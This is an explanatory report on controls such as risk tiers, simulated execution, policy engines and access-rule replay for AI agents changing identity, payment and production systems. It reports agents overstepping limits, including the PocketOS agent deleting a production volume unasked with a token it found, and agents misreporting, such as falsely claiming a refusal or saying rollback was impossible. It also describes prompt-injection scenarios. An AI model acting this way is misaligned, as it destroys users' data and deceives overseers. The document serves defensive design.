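# Staged rollout and simulated execution as controls on high-risk AI-driven changes to identity, payment and production systems

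## AI agents that change identity, payment and production systems

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and acts through software tools with limited human involvement. Companies now let agents edit the rules for who can log in to which systems, prepare payments, and change software and databases that customers are using. Only some of these changes are easy to undo. Engineers have controls, most of them older than AI agents, that keep a change from taking full effect until a person or a program has checked it. They can simulate the change, hold back its effects, release it to a few users first, or require a person to act before the last step.

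### The PocketOS deletion

Car-rental businesses use software from PocketOS, a small company, to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live production database. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which founder Jer Crane posted on X the next day, before he knew whether anyone could recover the data.

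The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system where developers try things out, it encountered a credential mismatch because one part of the system rejected the login details that another part presented. The agent tried to clear the error by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required an API token, a string of characters that serves as a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for every operation on the account.

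The agent then sent a single "volumeDelete" request for the volume that held the production data. Railway's interface checked that the token was valid and deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. This also deleted the backups, which Railway kept on the same volume. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day working from a three-month-old backup and helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

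Reports conflict on how much data PocketOS permanently lost. Techzine wrote that the company could not fully recover the last few months of data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, lists "significant data loss". Both match Crane's first post, which was out of date within days. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces his later message saying that Railway had recovered the data. Mason Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once the two were in contact. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote for Railway that the customer was running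 again with all its data.

The data was recovered, but the claim that all of it was comes from Railway, and Tom's Hardware said only that it was recovered "apparently in full". The half-hour figure also makes the recovery look somewhat faster than it was, because it starts when the two men connected, more than 30 hours into the outage.

The recovery was possible because Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site in case of fires and hardware failures. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard, and Crane could not get an answer for a day and a half about whether any copy had survived.

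Railway then extended its 48-hour delay on deleting volumes to deletions made through the API. Volumes deleted through the dashboard had always been recoverable for 48 hours, but API deletions had taken effect immediately. Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well, and it promised to review how customers create tokens. Crane wrote that every Railway token in effect had full permissions. Abdelwahab disputed this, listing narrower types that already existed, but conceded that the steps for creating a token did not make it obvious which type to choose.

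### Tool calls and commits

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it run code, call outside services or message other agents. The agent's language model only produces text. Some of that text takes the form of a tool call, which is a request for a program to perform an operation, such as deleting a file or sending a payment. A surrounding program reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next request. This loop continues until the task ends. Most controls on agents act between the request and its execution, when another program can refuse the call, delay it or redirect it to a system where it can do no harm.

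A proposed change is a description of what would happen. It is committed when it becomes durable or visible outside the system that prepared it. Railway's dashboard separates these steps. A user can add a service or remove a database, review the list of differences, and discard any of them, and nothing takes effect until the user presses "deploy". The call that deleted the PocketOS volume combined the proposal and the commit in one request, so there was no interval in which to review or discard the deletion.

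It is hard to measure how often AI agents take actions that cannot be undone. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls that its customers' agents made in late 2025 and early 2026, and found that 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude judged each call in isolation, so it would count a harmless-looking call as harmless even in the middle of a destructive sequence. It also could not tell real transactions from simulated ones. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so the figure is a weak guide to what agents do with payments.

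### Identity, payment and production systems

An identity system records which people and programs may log in and what each may do. Administrators usually grant permissions to groups and roles rather than to individuals, so one edited rule can lock out a whole company or let a stranger read everything a department can read.

A payment system records who is owed what and which account to pay, collects approvals and sends the money. If someone alters a supplier's bank details, every later payment to that supplier goes to the wrong account until somebody notices. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent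 uses and can then approve payments under the agent's name. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every entry.

Production systems are the live software and databases that customers depend on, not the copies that developers use for testing. Many companies often share one production system without their customers knowing. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* also describes an earlier, larger failure at AWS in October 2025, when a bug in automation software disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and the payment app Venmo for 15 hours. A change's reach, which engineers call its "blast radius", is the number of users, accounts or systems it affects at once. Even a change that looks small in writing can have a large reach.

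### What can be undone, by whom and until when

A change is reversible if someone can restore the recorded state from before it, which engineers call a rollback. An administrator who kept the old text of an access rule can put it back. (This restores the rule and nothing else. If an outsider copied files in the meantime, the outsider still has them.)

A change is compensable if a new action can offset it without undoing it. A company that pays the wrong supplier cannot erase the bank transfer, but the supplier can send a refund, and the books will then show two transactions that cancel out. Compensation usually requires someone else's cooperation, in this case the supplier's.

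A change is irreversible if the party that made it cannot restore the earlier state within the time that matters. Anthropic gives the example of emailing a customer.

Operations can't be sorted into these classes by type alone, because whether an operation can be reversed may depend on how much time has passed and how it was requested. Suppose a service keeps deleted accounts for thirty days before erasing them. The support desk can fully restore an account on day 29 but not on day 31, even though nobody has done anything further to it. Until April 2026, deleting a Railway volume through the dashboard was reversible for two days, while deleting it through the API was irreversible immediately.

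Whether a change can be reversed depends just as much on who owns the system. In August 2026 an AI assistant exploited an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that the agent could not reverse the removal, though the gym presumably could have, since it owned the list. Similarly, Railway, the hosting company, could restore PocketOS's database but Crane could not, and the restoration on Sunday came too late for customers at rental counters on Saturday. By the definition above, the deletion was irreversible for PocketOS, even though the data was later restored.

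An agent's statement about whether a change can be undone is unreliable. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit wiped a database and told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin then recovered the data by hand.

### What an agent adds to the risk of change

People have long deleted production databases by accident. The first difference with agents is speed. A deletion that takes nine seconds is over before a colleague could intervene, so a safeguard that relies on someone noticing in time offers little protection. The Directorate's guidance warns more generally that agents' processes can outpace human monitoring.

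AI agents also increase the volume of changes. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work by its coding agent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and a company can run many such sessions at once. If an agent makes a destructive mistake in one run out of a thousand, a company with a thousand runs a week should expect an average of one such mistake a week. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one in a given week is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

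The runs are not independent, though. They share a model, a set of instructions and often the same misleading file or tool description. The average stays at one mistake a week, but the mistakes bunch together: quiet weeks, and then a week in which forty runs misread the same configuration in the same way. A team of forty engineers will also make mistakes, but they will seldom all make the same one on the same afternoon. (Agents aren't perfectly repeatable either, and the Directorate's guidance points out that identical prompts can lead to different actions. This makes a shared error harder to catch in a test, because the test run may happen to go well.)

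An agent's inputs can also contain instructions. The model receives its user's instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore put instructions in an email or a web page for an agent to read, which is known as prompt injection. The guidance gives the example of a phishing email that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. An insider can also give an agent harmful instructions openly. In another of the guidance's scenarios, someone outside the privileged IT group asks a patching agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to write to those files.

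The usual safeguard is to write safety rules into the prompt. PocketOS had done so, but in Crane's words, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." When he asked the agent afterwards why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken. The model composed this reply on request, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, although Crane called it a confession. The main rule it quoted forbade destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code, and did not literally cover deleting a storage volume over the web. A human engineer would have understood the rule to cover the deletion anyway, and the agent interpreted it that way afterwards, but nothing in the system checked the call against either reading when the agent made it.

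Agents cannot be counted on to stop by themselves when the stakes rise. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, includes a task that starts with archiving a single file and then calls for permanently deleting everything in the documents folder. Google's Gemini 3 Flash carried out the whole instruction without asking for confirmation, deleted the archive it had just made, and reported success. That result covers only one model on one task, but the problem persists in newer models. In July 2026, Alexander Antipov reported on the Russian site SecurityLab (*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, 2026) that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment for a test one and destroyed the database, and that backups saved only part of the data.

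### Whether the agent was the problem

Many people in computer security think that this is the wrong lesson to draw from PocketOS. An analysis on Mondaq, a site for legal and business commentary, puts the case well. A token created for web domains could delete databases; the hosting company asked for no confirmation; the backups sat next to the data they were meant to protect; and nobody had set up the agent so that a human had to approve destructive commands. An employee or contractor in a hurry on a Friday afternoon could have done the same damage with the same token. Amazon has argued along these lines about a disruption of its own in December 2025, which the Financial Times had linked to its coding agent Kiro. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, and said that the same could happen with any developer tool "or manual action". (Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in this reading. It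 also made peer review mandatory for production access afterwards.)

This seems right as a guide to what needs fixing. Every change that Railway made would have protected PocketOS from a careless human too, and none depends on a better-behaved model. But it doesn't fully explain why the deletion happened. For years, Railway's interface had carried out any request that came with a valid token. This was tolerable because the caller was either a person who knew why they were deleting something or a script written by a person for that purpose. Abdelwahab makes roughly this point when he writes that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift. An engineer who runs into a login error in a test environment could search unrelated files for a password and use it to delete a storage volume, but most would ask a colleague first, and the old permissions relied on that unwritten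 habit.

The weight this deserves depends on how often agents and engineers each do such things, and neither Mondaq nor Railway gives a rate for either. The six agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Organisations that use them for riskier or more sensitive tasks need controls that remain effective whatever the agent does.

### The controls, and three that sound alike

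Simulated execution, staged execution and staged rollout are three different controls. A staging environment is a place to work, and the token gave the PocketOS agent access to systems outside the one it was working in. Suppose that an agent proposes a new rule for who may open customer invoices. In simulated execution, a program predicts which employees would gain or lose access, without changing any real permissions, and the prediction can be wrong. In staged execution, the agent carries out its task, but its edits go into a private copy or a queue, where they can be discarded and affect nobody unless someone commits them. In staged rollout, the rule is already live for one office, called the canary, where any mistake fully affects the staff, and it is extended to other offices only if measurements at the first stay good.

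A change goes through the controls in roughly this order. Risk classification comes first and assigns the change to a tier, which determines the gates it must pass. A gate is a point the change cannot get beyond until it meets a stated condition. Simulated execution then predicts the change's effects, and staged execution does the work while holding those effects back. Next comes independent verification by a person or program that does not share the agent's information, incentives or likely errors. Staged rollout then commits the change for the canary before widening it. The last control, a human action immediately before any irreversible step, can fall anywhere in this order. For example, a single bank transfer cannot be tried on a small fraction first, so a human has to act before any of the payment commits.

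## Sorting changes into risk tiers

A company whose agents make thousands of changes a day cannot have a person check every one, so it sorts changes into risk tiers and attaches a fixed set of controls to each tier. A change's tier depends on how much harm it would do if it were wrong, how likely it is to be wrong, how much of the harm is reversible, and how many users or systems it reaches.

Suppose an agent wants to correct the spelling of a job title in the staff directory. A mistake would annoy one person, and anyone in the office could fix it, so the change goes into the lowest tier and the agent makes it directly. Then the agent wants to edit the rule that determines which job titles can open the payroll files. That edit might also be a single word, but it applies to everyone with the title, and if the wrong people see salaries, the disclosure can't be undone. It goes into the highest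 tier, where it needs a simulation, a second check and a person's approval before it takes effect.

### Rating a change

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Some schemes rate the whole agent instead. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has a rubric of twelve dimensions, including reversibility and blast radius. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes a register of agents that also records autonomy, meaning the number of steps an agent takes between human checkpoints. An agent that takes more steps has more opportunities to do harm before a person checks its work. Rating the whole agent helps a company decide which permissions to grant, but it is too coarse for judging a single request, because the same agent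 may both draft memos and pay invoices.

Some of the inputs are visible in the request. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) estimates reach from the number of files involved, whether the command uses a wildcard (a symbol that matches every name) and whether it touches a live system. The chance of error is harder to know in advance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends human review for actions that are novel, low-confidence or irreversible. Novelty is a reasonable stand-in for the chance of error, since an agent has no track record with a kind of change it has never made.

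Reversibility needs the most care. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for counting a change as exactly restorable. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the party that made the change must be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed version. The payroll rule fails the last condition once an outsider has opened the files.

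### The AWS tiers and the six agencies' advice

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, part of its Agentic AI Lens design guidance, describes three tiers of agent actions. Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, and the agent performs them without asking. Notify actions carry medium risk, and the agent performs them but an operator is notified. Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible, and the agent waits until a person explicitly agrees. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. The safe default for a payment is not to pay, but the choice is less obvious for an urgent security patch, because waiting leaves the vulnerability open. Designers therefore have to choose the default for each kind of change beforehand.

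The notify tier is the weakest of these because the message arrives after the commit, too late to prevent the change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a short window, such as 30 seconds, in which the user can cancel before the action becomes final. This helps a user who is at the screen, but nobody will cancel a change that an agent makes overnight, so the notify tier suits only changes that someone could still undo in the morning.

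The six agencies are stricter about the middle. In their guidance of May 2026, several agents must approve an action of moderate stakes, and a high-stakes action needs a human's approval on top of the agents' agreement. A medium-risk change therefore waits for a second opinion, whereas under the AWS scheme it commits while the operator is still reading the notification. (How much that second opinion is worth depends on whether the approving agents are truly independent.)

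The agencies' wider advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks. Approval for high-stakes actions may still be needed because a low-risk task can lead to a high-risk action, as it did at PocketOS. The agencies want designers to ensure that an agent approved for low-risk tasks cannot move into riskier activities on its own, and a mandatory approval tier does that.

A company whose agent routinely rewrites access rules, prepares supplier payments or migrates live databases is acting against the agencies' advice, however many approvals it adds. The agencies give this advice because security practices and standards are still immature, so they may relax it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority is already more permissive. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes, as one possible arrangement, an agent that works alone and needs approval only at critical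 steps, such as deleting a database or paying more than a preset amount. A company that gives agents this work despite the advice should at least keep a tier for changes that no agent may make.

### When a gate is worth its cost

Review takes time, and a company can weigh its cost against the loss it prevents. On average, a gate pays when

p × H × (1 − r) × c > cost of review

where p is the chance that the change contains an error, H is the harm the error would do, r is the share of that harm the company could recover, and c is the chance that the review catches the error.

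Suppose a change has a 0.5% chance of error and a possible harm of $40,000, and the reviewer catches every error. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* prices a review as the reviewer's time multiplied by the wage and an overhead factor. Twelve minutes at $60 an hour, plus 25% for overhead, comes to $15. If none of the harm is recoverable, the review prevents an expected loss of $200. If 99% is recoverable, it prevents only $2, for a net loss of $13. The review breaks even when 92.5% of the harm is recoverable. If the reviewer catches only half the errors, the break-even point falls to 85%, but for a wholly irreversible change, even a reviewer who catches one error in ten prevents $20 of expected loss for $15.

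The formula treats each change as separate, though one unreviewed error often feeds into the next. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, model this with a cost per action of

T(a) = k(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, k is the cost of one review, h is the expected harm of one unreviewed action, and β measures how strongly errors spread. If errors don't spread, β is zero and the simple rule applies, which is to review everything when h exceeds k and nothing otherwise. If they do spread, the unreviewed share that minimizes total cost is (k − h)/2βh, as long as that lies between zero and one. If h is 80% of k and β is 1.5, for example, the simple rule would drop review altogether. In this model, that costs twice as much as reviewing everything, and the best policy leaves about 8% of actions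 unreviewed.

Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated these parameters in a real deployment. Loss data is also limited. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* checks its loss sizes against 31 public events, such as Equifax's $575 million settlement over its 2017 data breach, but these are not AI-agent claims and don't show how often such losses occur. The formula is therefore better for ranking changes than for pricing them. The ranking can still be useful because moving r from 0 to 99% changes the result by a factor of 100, and a company's guess at its own error rate is probably off by less than that.

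### When one loss would be ruinous

Expected loss does not distinguish many small losses from one that ends the business. Suppose a company has $1 million in reserves and its agents make 100 changes a week of a certain kind, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an irrecoverable loss of $1.4 million. The expected loss is $14 per change, so a $15 review costs more than it saves on average, and skipping review saves the company an average of $5,200 a year. But skipping review also creates a 5% chance of bankruptcy every year, or about 41% over ten years. The average includes savings from later years, which the company would not collect if it had already gone bankrupt.

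The company also can't check such a small probability against its own experience. If the true rate were 1 in 5,000, twenty times higher, the company would still have about a 35% chance of a year of these changes without an incident.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* argues that detection and undo are never enough for a harm that is irreversible and larger than the firm is willing to bear, because an alarm comes too late and there is nothing left to restore. The paper requires prevention instead. Either the agent cannot hold the permission at all, or the action goes through a separate path that involves no agents and has its own authorisation. This seems right, and it often does little to limit agents' useful work, since few of them need the ability to delete every backup or empty the main bank account.

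### How common irreversible actions are

Whether human approval is practical for a company depends on how many changes require it. The most direct evidence is still Anthropic's figure that 0.8% of calls, or one in 125, are irreversible. At that rate, a company whose agents make 50,000 calls a day would have 400 to review. At twelve minutes each, that is full-time work for ten people.

Anthropic sampled individual calls rather than whole tasks, so coding sessions with hundreds of small edits are heavily represented. Claude judged that a human was involved in some way in 73% of calls. That share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. These figures are upper limits, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

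A second measure comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), which covers 177,436 tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse, rose from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The 65% includes many changes that are easy to undo, such as edits to a file. Stein inferred usage from downloads and could not see whether anyone then called the tools. He rated the tools' stakes using a US ranking of occupations by the impact of their decisions. Most tools that change things were rated medium-stakes, but use of tools for potentially high-stakes financial transactions grew fast.

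Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 MCP tools on a scale from R0 (reading) to R4 (the strictest class), and put 21.5% in R4. This is compatible with Anthropic's 0.8%, because an agent can have several dangerous tools but mostly use harmless ones. The labels are still drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, only 75 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the others were stricter. If the stricter ratings are right, more calls need a reviewer than the draft implies.

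A company with more requests than its reviewers can handle will be tempted to move changes to a lower-risk tier to clear the queue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer for each tier. When requests exceed that limit, it recommends slowing the agents, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. Overloaded reviewers develop approval fatigue and start to approve changes by reflex.

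### Who assigns the tier, and what enforces it

The people who design or operate the system should decide which changes need human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners explicitly say that this decision should not be delegated to the agent. An agent that has misunderstood its task will usually misjudge the risk for the same reason. The PocketOS agent, for example, would presumably have rated its deletion as a minor fix. Agents also don't reliably report what they have done. Some agents in *AgentAbstain* took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

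Tool publishers are a better source of risk information, but not a sufficient one. MCP lets them attach hints to a tool, such as "read-only" or "destructive", but its specification warns against trusting hints from untrusted sources. Waghmare and Sufi compared the hints with their own labels for 481 tools and found 118 differences. For 20 tools, a company relying on the hints would have skipped an approval that the labels required, and for 41 it would have requested an approval that the labels didn't require. Since the labels are drafts, the comparison doesn't show whether the hints or the labels were wrong. The hints also can't indicate that a change is compensable, such as a payment that the supplier could refund.

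Once people have set the tiers, a program called a policy engine can enforce them by comparing each request with written rules before any tool runs. When an agent requests a payment, a gateway receives the request and sends the engine the agent's identity, the payee and the amount. The engine allows the request, refuses it or holds it for a person to decide. The gateway contacts the bank only after the engine or a person approves the payment. AWS has its customers write the tiers in Cedar, a language for permission rules, and applies them at the gateway.

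*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) puts refusal rules first and automatic approval rules second, and sends everything else to a person. With this order, if someone forgets to write a rule for a new operation, a reviewer spends a few minutes checking it, and the company avoids the risk of losing a database. Broad categories delay many safe changes, but narrow ones need constant maintenance.

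Unlike a rule in the agent's prompt, a rule in the engine doesn't depend on the model following it. A malicious email that changes what the agent requests can't change the engine's rules. But the engine can only check requests that pass through it. The PocketOS agent sent its deletion straight to Railway with a token it had found, so an engine that covered only the agent's approved tools would have missed the request. The gateway should therefore hold the powerful credentials, and the agent should have none that work without it.

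### Harmless-looking calls

It can be hard to tell what an operation does from its name. The command "python script.py" runs whatever the file contains, which could print the date or empty a database. Cursor, which makes the coding tool in the PocketOS case, says its classifier can open the relevant files before it decides whether to block a command. Similarly, a database query that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but it can also call a function that changes data.

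Waghmare and Sufi's scheme gives each tool the risk class of the broadest thing it can do, and lowers that class only for narrowly defined uses. A call doesn't qualify for a lower class just because it lacks an alarming word like "delete". Any call the classifier doesn't recognise goes into the strictest class.

Two calls that are harmless separately can also do damage together. Reading a customer file is routine, and so is visiting a web page, but an agent that does both could send the file's contents out in the web request. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that tracks whether the agent has read data and then requires approval before it contacts any destination not on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs of agents on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model. The guard would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 runs with an identifiable successful attack, while a rule that only separated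 reading from writing would have stopped it in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard added nine approval requests to the simpler rule's 1,895. All eleven additional catches came from treating web visits as a possible way for data to leave, so the result supports that rule more than it supports guards in general.

### Large changes in small pieces

If payments above a threshold need approval, an agent can pay any amount in instalments just below it. It can do this without bad intent. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a hypothetical procurement agent that may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. A supplier's web page contains a hidden instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. Each order is within the limit, but together they could total two million rupees.

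The remedy is a cumulative limit, which caps the total over a period as well as each action. With a limit of 200,000 rupees per supplier per week, the fifth full-size order in a week would have gone to a person. The same method works for deleted records, changed accounts or new permissions. The policy engine has to keep the count across all sessions and agents, or a second agent can start from zero. The period should also roll forward, because a limit that resets on the first of the month can be used in full just before midnight and again just after.

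Counting edits does not catch every risky change that is split across several requests. One request might give a group access to payroll, and another might add an outside contractor to that group. Each is a single small edit, but together they give the contractor access to payroll, which is only detected when a program computes who would have access after both.

### Classifications that go stale

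A classification that was right when it was written can be wrong a month later. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a support agent that retrieves account information and receives its permissions only once, at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component that the agent uses. Because the agent still relies on its old permissions, the attacker can reach account-management functions that should have required a new check, and from there the agents that handle billing and refunds. The guidance recommends evaluating every request against current information when it arrives.

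A change's correct tier can also shift when the tool behind it changes. Railway's new delay on API deletions changed their correct tier, although the command stayed the same. A supplier could also shorten such a delay without telling anyone. *POLAR* (2026) presents a gate that blocks a call unless it can find an acceptable sequence of actions to reverse the call, but someone has to prepare the underlying catalogue again for each new set of tools. A sensible precaution is to record which tool version each classification covers, give the classification an expiry date, and return the tool to the strictest tier when the version changes or the date passes.

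Backups need the same treatment, because a change placed in a lower tier thanks to a backup belongs there only while the backup works. Waghmare and Sufi require confirmation that someone has saved the earlier state before the call goes ahead. Without it, the stricter class applies again. Even a working backup becomes less useful as people keep working. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring the whole saved copy brought back the original text but erased what a colleague had written since.

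## Predicting a change's effects without making it

Once a change has a tier, the easiest next step is to predict its effects. Refusing a change before the commit wastes only the work that went into preparing it. After the commit, someone has to undo an unwanted change, compensate for it or live with it. Simulated execution comes before the other controls because it provides information about the consequences before the commit.

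A clean simulation lowers the chance that a change is wrong. Let p be the chance of an error beforehand and d the share of errors that the simulation exposes. If the simulation raises no false alarms, the chance that a change contains an error after passing is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

In the earlier example, a change had a 0.5% chance of an irreversible $40,000 error. If the simulation exposes 70% of errors, a change that passes has about a 0.15% chance of being wrong, and the expected loss falls from $200 to $60. But d is different for each kind of error. A simulation might expose every misspelled field name but never expose a payment to the wrong company. In that case, d is zero for wrong payees, and passing the simulation doesn't reduce the risk of paying the wrong company.

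### Checking the request and listing the differences

The simplest check compares the request with the tool's schema, a formal description of the operations the tool offers and the values each accepts. It rejects a request that names an operation that doesn't exist, leaves out a required value or puts text where a number belongs. A policy engine can apply the company's own rules at the same point. These checks are nearly instant and need no contact with the live system, but they don't show whether a well-formed request is the right one. For example, a payment to a supplier's old bank account passes if the account number is the right length.

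A list of differences also takes the system's current state into account. Terraform, a HashiCorp program, sets up servers, databases and networks to match a written configuration. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform reads the current state of the real objects, compares it with the configuration, and lists the actions needed to make them match. Suppose an agent renames a database in the configuration and expects a small update. If that kind of database can't be renamed in place, the list shows a deletion followed by a creation, and a reviewer can stop the change before the data is deleted.

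The list covers objects, not the people who depend on them. For the PocketOS deletion, it might have contained a single line naming the storage volume, with no hint that the backups were inside. It can also leave things out. Terraform has an option to skip reading the real objects, which HashiCorp warns can produce an incomplete or incorrect plan. Another option restricts the plan to selected objects, and HashiCorp notes that its automatic policy checks then cover only the selection. An agent that chooses its own options could therefore produce a clean plan by accident, so the gate should run the plan itself with fixed settings. (Saved plans also contain any passwords in the configuration as plain text. An agent that can read old plans can find credentials there, much as the PocketOS agent found its token.)

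Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many servers, shows why it matters where a simulation runs. A dry run on the developer's computer misses whatever the server would do to the request. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that the server fills in missing fields, sometimes with unexpected values, that add-on programs may overwrite other fields, and that merging an edit into an existing object can put lists in a surprising order. Kubernetes therefore added a dry run on the server. Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* says the server checks the request and fills in defaults as usual but doesn't store the result. A reviewer can see the object as the server would have saved it, but not whether the software would start.

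A simulation can also have side effects. Some of the checks that Kubernetes runs on a request change things as they run, and the design document *KEP-576* lists the usage quota check among those that might. *KEP-576* therefore requires add-on checks to declare that they support dry runs, and the server refuses the whole dry run if one of them doesn't. This is the right default, provided the gate treats a refused simulation as a failure. Otherwise, an agent could mistake the refusal for a technical glitch and make the real change without having simulated it.

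### Testing an access rule against real requests

A list of edits to access rules shows little about who will be affected. Cloud companies offer simulators that evaluate requests under the proposed rules. The simplest kind uses requests that the tester makes up. In the tool described in AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator*, an administrator picks a user, an action and a resource, such as a file store, and learns whether AWS would allow or deny the request and often which rule decided it. The simulator sends no real request. The administrator has to supply values for many of the conditions a rule can depend on, such as the user's network address, because the simulator doesn't have the production values. An administrator who doesn't test the payroll program's requests won't learn that it would lose access. AWS recommends checking the rules in the live environment afterwards.

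A replay tests a proposed change on requests that people and programs have already made. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* retrieves up to 90 days of recorded access attempts, evaluates each one under both the current and the proposed rules, and reports the attempts whose results differ. The logged results would be a less reliable baseline than a new run under the current rules, because someone may have changed other rules since the attempts were recorded, and the comparison would then include the effects of those changes too.

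Google's simulator has gaps that could matter to a busy company. It supports only some types of resource, can't evaluate rules with conditions, and fails if there are more than 5,000 log entries to replay. Google Cloud says the log replayed by its related simulator for rules that deny access can end up to ten days before the simulation, so a program installed last week might not appear in it.

Uber built its own replay tool after an accidental rule change on a central gateway left Uber Eats customers unable to modify their orders. Staff who propose a change see a report in about 30 seconds. For its more detailed rules, Uber keeps the replay fast by storing each combination of user, action and resource only once, however often it occurs. The reviewer can rerun the replay in case other changes have made the first report out of date. The reviewer can also test several pending changes together,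 which helps catch edits that cause harm only in combination. The tool can't yet handle rules that depend on attributes looked up at the moment of access.

Replay is much better at finding lost access than at finding unwanted access. If a new rule blocks someone who opened the payroll files last month, the replay shows the loss. But if the rule opens those files to 200 contractors, the replay shows nothing unless one of them had already tried to open the files and failed. Uber's tool starts automatically only when a change removes a permission, which is about 10% of changes, although Uber says that many of the other 90% could grant more than the author intended. To find unwanted access, a tool can compute from the rules who could open the files before and after the change, whether or not anyone has tried.

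Uber also discards the logs of services where only programs change the rules, because it designed the tool for human decisions. That saves space, but a company that lets agents edit its access rules would need to keep those logs.

Microsoft Entra, Microsoft's identity service, tests rules on new sign-ins rather than old ones. An administrator saves a sign-in rule in report-only mode, and according to Microsoft, the system then evaluates it at every real sign-in and logs the result without enforcing it. Microsoft's AI agent for these rules creates its suggestions in report-only mode, so people can review the projected impact before the rules take effect. However, a report-only rule that checks whether a device meets company standards can still make Macs and phones repeatedly prompt users to select a certificate.

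Report-only mode also can't show what a user would have done. If a rule demands a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, the log records "user action required" because nobody asked the user for the code. The user might have typed it within seconds, or might have no phone registered. Microsoft offers a separate tool, What If, for sign-ins too rare to appear in a log. In Microsoft's example, an invented company uses What If to check that a payroll rule would apply in the intended situations, and uses report-only mode to measure the effect on ordinary staff.

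### A rule that locks out the emergency administrator

Suppose a company has 1,200 accounts, and an agent proposes a rule that every sign-in must come from a company-managed laptop and include a second proof of identity. A program replays last week's sign-ins under the rule and sorts the accounts by result.

| Result under the proposed rule | Accounts |
|---|---|
| Would have signed in as before | 1,021 |
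| Would have had to give a second proof | 46 |
| Would have lost access | 37 |
| Did not sign in that week | 96 |

Of the 37 accounts that would have lost access, 29 belonged to contractors who used their own laptops and seven to employees whose laptop registration had lapsed. The last was the emergency administrator account. Companies keep such an account for when the normal sign-in system is broken, so it deliberately doesn't depend on a managed laptop. If the rule also locked out the ordinary administrators, nobody in the company could remove it.

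The 37 accounts are 3.4% of those that signed in, so a gate that passed any rule affecting fewer than 5% would have approved this rule. The gate therefore needs a list of accounts that must never lose access. Uber plans a similar check, in which every rule change would have to pass tests that the service's owner writes.

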